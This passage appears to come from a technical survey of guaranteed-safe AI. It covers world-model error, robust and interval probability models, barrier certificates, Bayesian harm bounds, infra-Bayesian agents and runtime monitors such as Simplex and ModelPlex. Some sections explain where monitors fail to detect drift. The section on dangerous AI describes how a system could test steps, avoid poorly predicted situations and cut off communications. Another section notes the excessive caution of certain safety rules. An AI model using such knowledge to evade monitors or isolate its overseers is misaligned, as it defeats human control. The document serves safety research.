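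This result is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem assumes that the two rankings differ and shows only that they don't differ just in ties. The reversals may also be tiny, so the paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to limit their size. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 points and that the model's probabilities are wrong by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 per step. Over an effective horizon of 32 steps, one controller can't score more than 1 point higher than another in the model and also more than 1 point lower in the real world. Over 1,000 steps, the limit rises to about 500 points.

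Short planning horizons help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual scores for a controller that swings up a two-part pendulum. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

Over longer runs, the gap can be large. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, tested a learned model of the game Pong. It overpredicted the agent's score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000. Another model predicted success in 21 of 23 attempts in which a simulated robot arm failed to move a cube. A few mistakes caused most of the error. In 14 Pong runs, replacing an average of 2.7 predicted steps with real ones corrected the predicted result. The steps with the largest visible errors were often harmless, and starting with those required replacing 6.

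Some of this optimism comes from the training data and would exist even without search. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, point out that recorded demonstrations mostly show robots succeeding, so models trained on them get few examples of failure. The two uncorrected models they tested overestimated success rates, most of all for the weakest controllers, which are the ones a verifier most needs to reject.

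### Penalties and repairs

One family of remedies discourages the agent from entering poorly understood regions. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted score wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL treats any step into an unfamiliar region as ending the run with a low score.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots inside a video model and reduces their reward when the predicted video is unreliable. A separate network scores the unreliability of each stretch of video from 0 to 1, and the reward is multiplied by 1 − α × score, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The best α was 0.3 for two groups of tasks and 1 for a third. The robot can learn from false successes if the penalty is too weak, and loses useful practice if it is too strong.

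In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead started many of the imagined runs near the difficult moments of a task, so that errors had less time to build up. They also collected new data with the improved controller and refitted the model, much as Ross and Bagnell did with their simulated helicopter.

The table compares the robots' success rates before training in the model, after training with WMPO (an earlier method that largely treats its video model as accurate), and after training with the newer methods.

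| Test | Before | WMPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated tasks | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, simulated tasks | 48.7% | 56.8% | 63.7% |

Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model than WMPO's, so the remedies don't account for the whole difference. On the longest simulated tasks, WMPO brought no improvement, while Jiang and colleagues' method raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. Chen and colleagues also tried a real robot, which succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts instead of 27, but that is too few attempts to conclude much.

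Other researchers repair the model itself. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to match how recorded robot runs unfolded as well as how they looked. On four real tasks, training a controller in the uncorrected model raised its success rate by 8 percentage points, and training in the corrected model raised it by 20. The corrected model also estimated success more accurately, though Liu and colleagues note that the model stays fixed while the controller changes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two runs generated by the model and asking which is more physically realistic, because asking which is better at the task could reward the agent for walking through walls. In a test where a program replaced the people, 1,600 such judgements raised the accuracy of their model of medium-sized mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator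 Learning* treats training the model as a game in which an opponent searches for the controller whose predicted and real scores differ most, and the developer improves the model to reduce that difference.

Even a flawed model often leads to better choices, as in Gelman's account of the curse, and the uncorrected models still improved the robots. But none of these methods provides a limit on how often the resulting robot will fail. Developers measured the success rates in the table by running the robots in a simulator or laboratory.

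### When the environment reacts

A planner can also make its model wrong by acting on it. Suppose a self-driving car fails to stop for 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out in front of it. Before the car's release, developers correctly measure that 2% of pedestrians step out in front of traffic. The model therefore predicts 2 collisions per million pedestrians, well under a limit of 5. But people learn that the car nearly always stops, and soon 20% of them step out. The car's failure rate is unchanged, but there are now 20 collisions per million pedestrians.

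In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of problem *performative prediction*, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to describe. Refitting the model after each release doesn't always lead to a stable model. Suppose a side road takes 10 minutes when it is empty and 30 when everyone uses it, while the main road always takes 20. A navigation service that has seen the side road empty sends everyone there, and the trip takes 30 minutes. After refitting, the service sends everyone back to the main road, and the side road is empty again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for certain well-behaved ways of measuring error, repeated refitting does lead to a stable model if the data change little enough in response to each change in the model.

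Even then, the resulting model is accurate, but the situation it describes may be unsafe. Once the car's developers refit their model, it will correctly predict 20 collisions per million, four times the limit.

Climate projections can influence emissions, but climate scientists treat emissions as an input and run their models for several possible paths. A verifier can do the same with people's reactions. In the example, it can prove that collisions stay within 5 per million as long as no more than 5% of pedestrians step out. After the release, the developers can measure the share of pedestrians who step out to check whether the condition still holds. This is much harder when the reaction is slow or takes an unexpected form, such as a city redesigning its crossings around the cars.

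### What an engineer can do that a climate scientist can't

However, engineers can forbid plans that lead to situations the model represents poorly. Climate scientists don't have this option, because they can't stop the atmosphere from warming beyond the range of past observations. In the example with two groups of 50 plans, allowing only the well-understood plans reduces the average gap between estimated and true risk from over 2 points to about 0.2.

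The rule has to be a firm limit. With Chen and colleagues' penalty at 0.3, a stretch of video with the worst possible reliability score still keeps 70% of its reward, so a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty. This may be acceptable in training, where a mistake wastes only some practice time, but a guarantee needs something closer to MOReL's approach, in which no predicted gain makes up for entering an unfamiliar region.

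Someone also has to decide where the model is reliable. If a learned network decides, the planner will tend to favour places where the network is overconfident, which brings back the optimizer's curse. It is safer to base the boundary on test results and define it by conditions that sensors can check, such as "in the main corridor, below one metre per second". For fundamental physics, this restriction rules out almost nothing useful, since Dalrymple and colleagues observe that quantum gravity, where current theories break down, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. For a learned model of a warehouse, the restriction may mean giving up the shortcut even on days when no forklift is there.

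Engineers can also simplify the environment until it matches the model. Railways fence their tracks, and factories put robots in cages. The owner of the water tank can divert the gutter and fit a lid, which makes the original equations correct. Engineers can simplify the planner too. A planner that chooses from ten approved plans has far fewer chances to find the model's errors than one that searches a million.

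These measures suit an AI system that controls a warehouse or a water tank better than one that advises millions of people, because nobody can limit what those people do with the advice.

### Does a dangerous AI system prove that good models exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues make an argument that would apply even to such open settings. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which would require it to predict the consequences of its actions. So if AI can become that dangerous, they conclude, "it is possible to create sufficiently accurate world models".

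If a long plan can succeed reliably, then some of its consequences are predictable. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to model its response to an AI system. But a guarantee needs the model to be accurate along every course of events that the system's permitted actions could lead to, while a plan needs it to be accurate along only one.

Suppose a river has 200 stepping stones, some of them loose. To plan a crossing, someone needs to know that ten particular stones are firm. To guarantee that a walker who may step anywhere won't fall in, they would need to know about all 200. The number of possible sequences of actions also grows quickly with the number of decisions. A system that chooses among three actions 20 times in a row has about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

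The planner may not even need to know about its ten stones in advance, because it can test each stone before putting its weight on it and go back if the stone moves. Someone breaking into a computer does the same, trying one way in after another. If they get in, that shows they can notice and correct mistakes, which takes much less knowledge than predicting the whole course of the break-in. Like the engineer, a dangerous system can also choose plans that avoid whatever it predicts badly, or simplify its surroundings, for example by cutting off communications.

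Even if an accurate model exists, a verifier might not be able to use it. The dangerous system's knowledge might be spread through billions of network weights that nobody can read. Developers could ask the system to write its knowledge down as equations, but they would need to check those equations without relying on a system they don't trust.

The argument is stronger when the system's actions are restricted. If ropes close off every stone except the ten firm ones, a guarantee requires knowing about only those ten. Similarly, a verifier that permits a narrow set of actions needs a model of only what those actions can lead to. That model still has to account for everything the environment might do in the meantime, including a flood that covers all the stones, even though a planner that only has to succeed on most days could ignore the flood.

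## Can one guarantee cover many possible models?

Since nobody can be sure of having the right world model, a verifier can try to prove that a system is safe under every model in a set. If the real world behaves like any model in the set, the guarantee holds, even if nobody knows which one. This is the main technical answer to *misspecification*, the case in which none of the models under consideration is true. A larger set is more likely to include the true model, but makes the proof harder because the system must be safe under more models.

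### Models that allow more than can happen

Dalrymple and colleagues would most like world models to be *sound abstractions* of physical law. An abstraction replaces detailed states with coarser ones, for example by recording only which one-unit band the water in the tank is in. It is sound if, whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the abstract model allows a move between the matching coarse states. Every real sequence of states then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if none of the counterparts ends in an overflow, no real sequence does either.

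A sound abstraction may also allow things that can't happen, which makes it an *overapproximation*. The extra possibilities never make a proof wrong, but they can prevent the verifier from finding one. Suppose the model records only that the level is somewhere between 10 and 13 when the valve begins to close. The level could be 12.9 at that point, and the tank would overflow while the valve shut, so the verifier rejects a safe controller. With bands one unit wide, the level starts between 10 and 11 and ends below 13, and the controller passes. Narrower bands cause fewer false alarms, but the verifier has more bands to check.

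To prove that an abstraction is sound, a verifier needs a precise description of the real system to compare it with. For the tank, that description would be a more detailed model of water and pipes, and the engineer who wrote it may have overlooked the gutter too.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a *nondeterministic* model of people, which assigns each person a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI. A set of behaviours can stay readable, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

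Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. If people move at up to 2 metres per second, the gap between the robot and a person shrinks by at most 1.5 metres while the robot brakes. A robot that brakes whenever someone is within 1.5 metres will have stopped by the time anyone touches it. The proof uses no statistics about how people walk, and it covers a worker who is distracted or trying to get hit. But the guarantee holds only if the set of movements the proof considers includes everything people will actually do, so it doesn't cover someone who runs or who steps out from behind a shelf a metre away.

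### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Almost anything could happen with some tiny probability, so a verifier often needs to know how likely events are as well as which ones are possible. A *Markov decision process* gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A *robust* Markov decision process gives a set of possible probabilities instead. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting calculation as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the worst probabilities that the set allows. In the most common version, the set is defined by an interval for each probability.

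Suppose the safety specification allows at most a 0.5% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. An engineer's best estimate of the risk is 1 in a million per step, but the interval around that estimate goes higher. The verifier has to use the top of the interval:

| Top of the interval, per step | Chance of failure over 1,000 steps | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | Yes |
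| 5 in a million | 0.499% | Barely |
| 10 in a million | 0.995% | No |

The system passes at the best estimate of the risk per step, but fails if the interval around that estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. To pass, the interval's upper end must be no higher than about 1 in 200,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 steps without a failure. The result also holds if the risk changes from step to step, as long as it stays inside the interval.

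When a step has several outcomes, their worst-case probabilities must still add up to 1. Suppose a robot has a 90–98% chance of arriving, a 1–8% chance of getting stuck and a 0.1–1% chance of colliding. To find the worst case, the verifier starts with the lower limits, which add up to 91.1%, and assigns the remaining 8.9 points to the worst outcomes first. Colliding gets 0.9 points, getting stuck gets 7, and arriving gets the last point. The worst case is therefore a 1% chance of colliding, an 8% chance of getting stuck and a 91% chance of arriving. The verifier repeats this calculation for every state and action, using the results for later states to value earlier ones.

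The guarantee holds if the true probabilities are inside their intervals. The standard calculation also takes the worst case for each state and action separately, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose one corridor carries a 1% risk only when the floor is wet, and the next carries a 1% risk only when it is dry. The real risk of passing through both is 1% in any weather, but taking the worst case for each corridor separately gives nearly 2%. A verifier could account for such links between probabilities, but Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a controller then becomes NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large model.

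*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also matters whether an interval may include zero when a requirement has no time limit, such as "the drone keeps returning to its base". A move with even a small positive probability will eventually happen if the drone tries often enough, but a move with probability zero never will. If every possible move has a lower limit above zero, no choice of probabilities within the intervals can rule any of them out, and faster methods work. Models learned from observations meet this condition because every observed move gets a positive probability. But a move that nobody has observed gets a probability of exactly zero. In a model learned in dry weather, rain from the gutter would be such a move, and widening the other intervals wouldn't add it.

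Bahmani and colleagues also show what size of model current methods can handle. Their drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million possible transitions, and their spacecraft models had 3,200 to 7,200 states and up to 6 million transitions. They checked these against complex requirements using eight processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. But each state stands for a whole region of positions and speeds. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions take six numbers, and dividing each into just ten ranges gives a million regions.

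The software that built these models comes from work that assumes the system's linear equations are known and only the random noise is unknown. The resulting set of models covers many kinds of noise but no structural error in the equations. Bahmani and colleagues also describe a 2025 method for systems with unknown nonlinear equations. It requires a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes between states, and measurements at separate points can't establish such a limit.

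### Barrier certificates

Engineers can often avoid dividing a system into regions by finding a *barrier certificate*. This is a function *B* of the system's state that is zero or less in every starting state and greater than zero in every unsafe state. Wherever *B* equals zero, the system must move in a direction that lowers *B* under any disturbance within an agreed limit. The system cannot become unsafe without *B* rising above zero, which this condition prevents.

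Suppose the tank gets a valve that adjusts continuously, so that the level *h* changes at the rate

−0.5(*h* − 6) + *w*,

where *w* is any flow the engineer didn't expect. Take *B* = (*h* − 6)² − 36, which is zero when *h* is 0 or 12. At 12 the controller lowers the level at a rate of 3, so the water can't rise past 12 as long as *w* stays below 3. Below that limit *w* may vary in any way, so the proof covers a gutter that adds 1 unit, but not a burst pipe that adds 4. Errors in the model of the valve count towards *w* too, so the limit has to hold for everything the equation leaves out, all added together.

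A similar method works for random systems. It requires that *B* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most *c* per step on average under every probability distribution in the set. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is then at most the starting value of *B* plus *nc*. If *B* starts at 0.001 and *c* is 0.000004, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.5%.

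A suitable function is hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann expects this difference to help with systems such as a neural network that controls a power grid, where nobody may be able to write the function by hand. Developers can train a second neural network to serve as *B* and check it with a small, trusted program. This saves labour, but the trained function covers only the disturbances that someone included in the condition.

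### Averaging over theories

A verifier can give each theory a weight and average their predictions, instead of preparing for the worst theory. Suppose the risk of failure per step is 1 in a million under a theory with a weight of 90%, and 10 in a million under another with a weight of 10%. The average chance of failure over 1,000 steps is 0.19%, which is within the 0.5% limit. A verifier that requires safety under both theories would reject the system, because the chance of failure under the second is almost 1%. The average would exceed the limit only if the second theory had a weight of about 45% or more.

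If the weights are well founded, averaging makes better use of the evidence, and insisting on the worst case may rule out a useful system. But new evidence only moves weight between the theories on the list. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can happen when the true theory isn't on it. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely, so by Bayes' rule it puts the chance of heads at (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). But the results come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on). After 31 flips, 21 of them heads, the agent puts the chance of heads at two-thirds, just before 32 tails in a row. It makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run, however much data it collects.

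Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories, one of which is correct. The highest estimate of harm from any theory is at least as high as the correct theory's estimate, so acting on the highest is safe. But in a large set, some theory may always predict that the proposed action is dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues weight the theories by plausibility and drop those that the evidence has made implausible.

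Their rule ranks the theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *p* be the weight that the true theory had at the start, and let δ be the chance of error that the user will accept. If α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

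true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that is kept.

The proof relies on the true theory having produced the data, so the data rarely count heavily against it. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's weight never increases. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ*p*. When this holds, the rule always keeps the true theory, because δ*p* is more than α and the combined weight is at most 1.

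Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. For up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions with different average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. With α near zero, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. Explosions were common with α near 1, where the rule blocked few actions. At values in between, the rule performed much like simple averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

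The bound holds only if the true theory starts with a positive weight *p*, because no α is small enough when *p* is zero. Someone also has to choose a lower limit for *p*. If that limit is one in a billion, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 1 in 20 billion, and the committee would include a great many alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory isn't on the list and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories closest to it, meaning those that best predict the recorded data. A theory can predict those data well and still be wrong about an action nobody has tried, as with the delivery robot's model of the shortcut. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations instead, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

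### Hypotheses that leave things open

A hypothesis that describes only part of the world is easier to get right. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every observation. In *imprecise probability*, a hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. The set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, for which no single probability can be justified. An agent values each choice by the lowest expected result that any distribution in the set gives it.

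*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with balls drawn from an urn. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the ball is red, and the agent knows only that between 20% and 80% of the balls are red. The agent should pay at most 20 for this ticket, and at most 20 for one that pays 100 if the ball is not red. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either outcome would pay up to 50 for each ticket, as they would if they knew that exactly half the balls were red.

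*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning built on such sets. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents it as a way to solve the problem of priors that exclude the truth. For example, one hypothesis might be that every tenth coin flip comes up heads, with nothing assumed about the others. If this is true, the agent can learn it and win bets on every tenth flip, even if none of its hypotheses describes the rest of the sequence.

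Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but modelling people requires a set of probabilities, partly because their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. Appel and Kosoy require only that the real environment always stays within the limits set by at least one hypothesis. The probabilities can vary in any way within those limits, even to the agent's disadvantage.

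They then bound the agent's *regret*, which is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis from the start. When a task repeats in a small world with a fixed number of states, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so after a hundred times as many attempts, the average regret per attempt is about a tenth as large. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as it could guarantee by knowing the most favourable one, so including a vague hypothesis doesn't make it permanently pessimistic.

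This is weaker than assuming the exact truth is on the list, but it could still be false. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true but guarantees nothing useful, and any more specific hypothesis could be wrong. A limit on average regret also permits serious mistakes while the agent is learning, which may be acceptable if a robot might drop a plate but not if it could start a fire. Appel and Kosoy add that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

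Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. The agent keeps a list whose entries each contain a probability distribution, a scale factor λ and an offset *b*. Under each entry, a plan's value is λ times its expected reward, plus *b*, and the agent judges the plan by the lowest of these values. After an observation, the agent removes the possibilities that have been ruled out, but adds the reward it would have expected from them to *b*. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, because it still assesses the worst case for the plan as a whole. With only one entry on the list, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

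In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One lever gave 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the lever with the best expected result.

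| Worlds and starting belief | Runs with a catastrophe, infra-Bayesian | Runs with a catastrophe, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky; Bayesian believes 99% | 4% | 4% |
| 99% risky; Bayesian believes 1% | 4% | 65% |
| 1% risky; Bayesian believes 1% | 0% | 1.5% |

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically lost 39.6 points because of its caution, as much as it would lose by pulling the poorer lever 99 times. The Bayesian agent typically lost 0.4 points.

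The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can handle badly wrong weights on its hypotheses, but it didn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing. Both agents had the trap among their hypotheses, though the Bayesian agent gave it a low probability. Without that hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid the better lever. Aryal and colleagues have so far tried the method only on small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world.

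### Proofs meant to hold in any environment

At the top of the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so nobody has to choose a set of worlds to cover. Proofs about software come close to this. The seL4 kernel prevents programs on the same computer from reading or changing each other's memory without permission. Its proof covers every sequence of requests a program could make, including attacks nobody has thought of.

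DARPA, the US military's research agency, used such software in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which Ammann cites as evidence that the approach can work. In its best-known demonstration, engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software using seL4 and other verified components. They then gave professional hackers control of the part that ran the camera. The hackers could crash that part but couldn't break out of it to interfere with the flight controls.

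These proofs still assume that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual specifies and that the memory keeps what the program stored. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession. This disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and can change data that the program has no permission to touch. In the model of the computer, reading one memory cell never changes another, so a proof based on that model can't rule out the attack.

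Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan to build verified systems from simple hardware parts, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and will reveal tampering. The plan would replace the assumption that the chip follows its manual with assumptions about materials, manufacturing and what an attacker can do to the device. These assumptions may be safer, but they are still part of a world model.

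### How wide should the set be?

In the warehouse example, the engineer could cover people who run by assuming that anyone might move at up to 15 metres per second, which is faster than any human. The robot would then have to brake whenever someone was within 8 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. With the original limit of 2 metres per second, the robot could do its work, but the guarantee would not cover anyone moving faster. For a chatbot, a set of models covering every possible reaction to its advice would include harmful reactions to almost anything it wrote, so the verifier could approve almost no replies.

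Gelb gives an example in which doing nothing is the right choice. An agent can bet on the answer to a yes-or-no question, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Each answer is equally likely, so betting on a randomly chosen question would earn 5 cents on average. In the example, though, an opponent who knows the answers and can predict the agent's bets chooses which of two questions to ask. The agent wins only if it would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set of models includes such an opponent refuses to bet. If the questions are really chosen at random, refusing costs it an average of 5 cents each time.

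Inaction is less of a problem when a working system already exists. Delgrange describes a method called safe policy improvement, which keeps every model consistent with the data and replaces the current controller only if the new one is better in all of them. When data are scarce, many models remain and few changes pass, so the old controller stays in use. This is reasonable if the old controller has a good record, but it doesn't help with a new kind of system that has no record. Delgrange adds that the method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general environments.

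More data can narrow a set, but no proof within the framework can show that the set is wide enough. To prove that the unexpected flow into the tank will always stay below 3, the engineer would need a larger model that includes roofs, rainfall and pipes, and would have to assume that this model leaves out nothing important. Using every available model doesn't show that the set is wide enough either, because models can share errors, as climate models do.

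The engineer can still calculate how wide the set could be before the proof fails. The proof for the tank fails when the unexpected flow reaches 3, and the proof for the system with the 0.5% limit fails when the risk reaches about 5 in a million per step. Someone who knows the local drains can judge whether a flow of 3 is plausible, even if they don't understand the proof. Ammann expects this kind of judgement to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions.

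## Can a wrong model be noticed in time?

The engineer whose proof covers any unexpected flow below 3 can also measure that flow while the tank is running and have the inlet shut if it approaches 3. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether observations still agree with the world model. With a monitor, the guarantee changes from "the system is safe" to "the system is safe while observations fit the model, and otherwise a fallback takes over". Ammann includes such monitoring in the plans for the Safeguarded AI programme as an extra layer of defence.

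### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers have long used a design called *Simplex* to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system and may be a neural network nobody can verify, a simpler safe controller kept in reserve, and a monitor that determines when to switch. The Boeing 777 likewise has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one.

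The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. Engineers therefore calculate a region of states from which recovery is provably possible, and the monitor switches before the system leaves it. If the calculated region is too small, the monitor interrupts the better controller unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) recalculated the region as conditions changed and switched between several safe controllers. They tested this on a path-following robot, in simulation and on hardware, and report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

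This protects against a bad controller, but the region comes from a model of the robot. If that model is wrong, the monitor may switch too late.

### Deriving the check from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) added a check on the model itself. Its example is another water tank, whose controller chooses a flow *f* at least once every *ε* seconds. The water level *x* changes at rate *f* and must stay between 0 and a maximum *m*. The controller never chooses a flow above (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, so the tank can't overfill before the next decision.

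An obvious check is whether the level is still below *m*, but this fails only once the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model could have produced the change since the last reading. If the level was *x* and is *x*⁺ after *t* seconds, the conditions are

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f* × *t*,  0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*,  *x* ≥ 0 and *x*⁺ ≥ 0.

A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model. It tries to prove that, for all possible readings, some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones. The proof fails because the claim is false for some readings, but the attempt yields the arithmetic conditions that would complete it, and these become the monitor. Because the prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, the monitor only has to put numbers into a formula during operation.

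Mitsch and Platzer prove that the real system is safe at the latest reading if the model is safe from certain starting states, the system starts in one of them, and every pair of consecutive readings so far has passed the check. Each pair that passes is a step the model allows, so together the readings form a run of the model, and the model's safety proof covers every run from those starting states.

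The theorem doesn't cover what happens between readings or after the latest one. ModelPlex has two more checks for that. The first is made before each command reaches the valve, and compares the command with what the verified controller would allow. The second tests whether the command would still be safe if the real flow exceeded it by up to some amount *δ*. The level could then reach *x* + (*f* + *δ*)*ε* before the next decision, so *f* must be at most (*m* − *x*)/*ε* − *δ*. Someone has to supply *δ*, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

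The simulated tank had a maximum level of 1, and its controller made a decision every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds the controller's command would have added too much water, so the command check replaced it with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an inflow that wasn't in the model added 0.05 per second. The model check detected this at 14 seconds, after an extra 0.1 had entered, whereas the command check alone would have missed it. The tank avoided overflowing only because the disturbance was small.

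### What the sensors have to get right

Gauge readings never satisfy an equation exactly, so a monitor that required *x*⁺ = *x* + *f* × *t* would raise the alarm constantly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that each reading is within a known error bound of the true value. Their monitor checks whether some possible true values within those bounds fit the model. The guarantee no longer holds if a sensor breaks and its error exceeds the bound.

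A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose the model has another aircraft flying at a constant speed, and the sensor can be off by up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so readings of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75 pass because neither change exceeds 0.2. But the first reading puts the speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the last between 0.65 and 0.85, so no constant speed fits both. Mitsch and Platzer therefore have the monitor keep a running range of the values that fit all the readings so far, and raise an alarm when that range is empty.

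### A car in a simulator

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, tried the method on a simulated car. Their safety specification required the car to stay near a planned path and be within the speed limit at each waypoint. They proved this for a simple model of a car that follows arcs and straight lines, with a tolerance of 1 metre, and generated a monitor whose machine code also comes with a proof. They then connected the monitor to AirSim, a driving simulator with more complicated physics, and used braking as the fallback.

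The table shows how often each check failed for their slowest steering program of the type that performed best, and for amateur human drivers.

| Course and driver | Average speed | Command check failed | Model check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, program | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns, human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, program | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns, human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
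| Wide, fast curves, program | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves, human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never violated the safety specification. But when the model check fails, the proof no longer covers the car, and braking has only a weaker guarantee that depends on further assumptions. The check failed about two-thirds of the time on the fast course, so the proof explains little of the car's safety there. The slow courses are better evidence for the method, since a very simple model was adequate more than 90% of the time. Bohrer and colleagues also assumed perfect sensing.

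### Monitors for learned models

A learned world model may not contain equations that a theorem prover can use, but a monitor can still compare the model's predictions with what happens. When the model predicts only probabilities, it is hard to decide how much mismatch is too much.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. Suppose the model gives a valve a 2% chance of sticking at each step, and the gambler suspects 4%. The gambler's money doubles whenever the valve sticks and shrinks by about 2% whenever it doesn't. If the model is right, these bets break even on average, so the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting amount. If the monitor raises an alarm only at that point, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

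If the valve really sticks 4% of the time, the alarm comes after roughly 580 steps. If the modeled probability is one in a million and the true probability is two in a million, it takes about 12 million steps. Kurečka and colleagues also stress the choice of observations, since a monitor that bets only on the valve will never detect errors involving the gutter.

Other monitors adjust a robot's caution gradually. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the state the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest observation. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the model might be and evaluates each action by the worst state in that range, so the robot becomes more cautious as errors grow.

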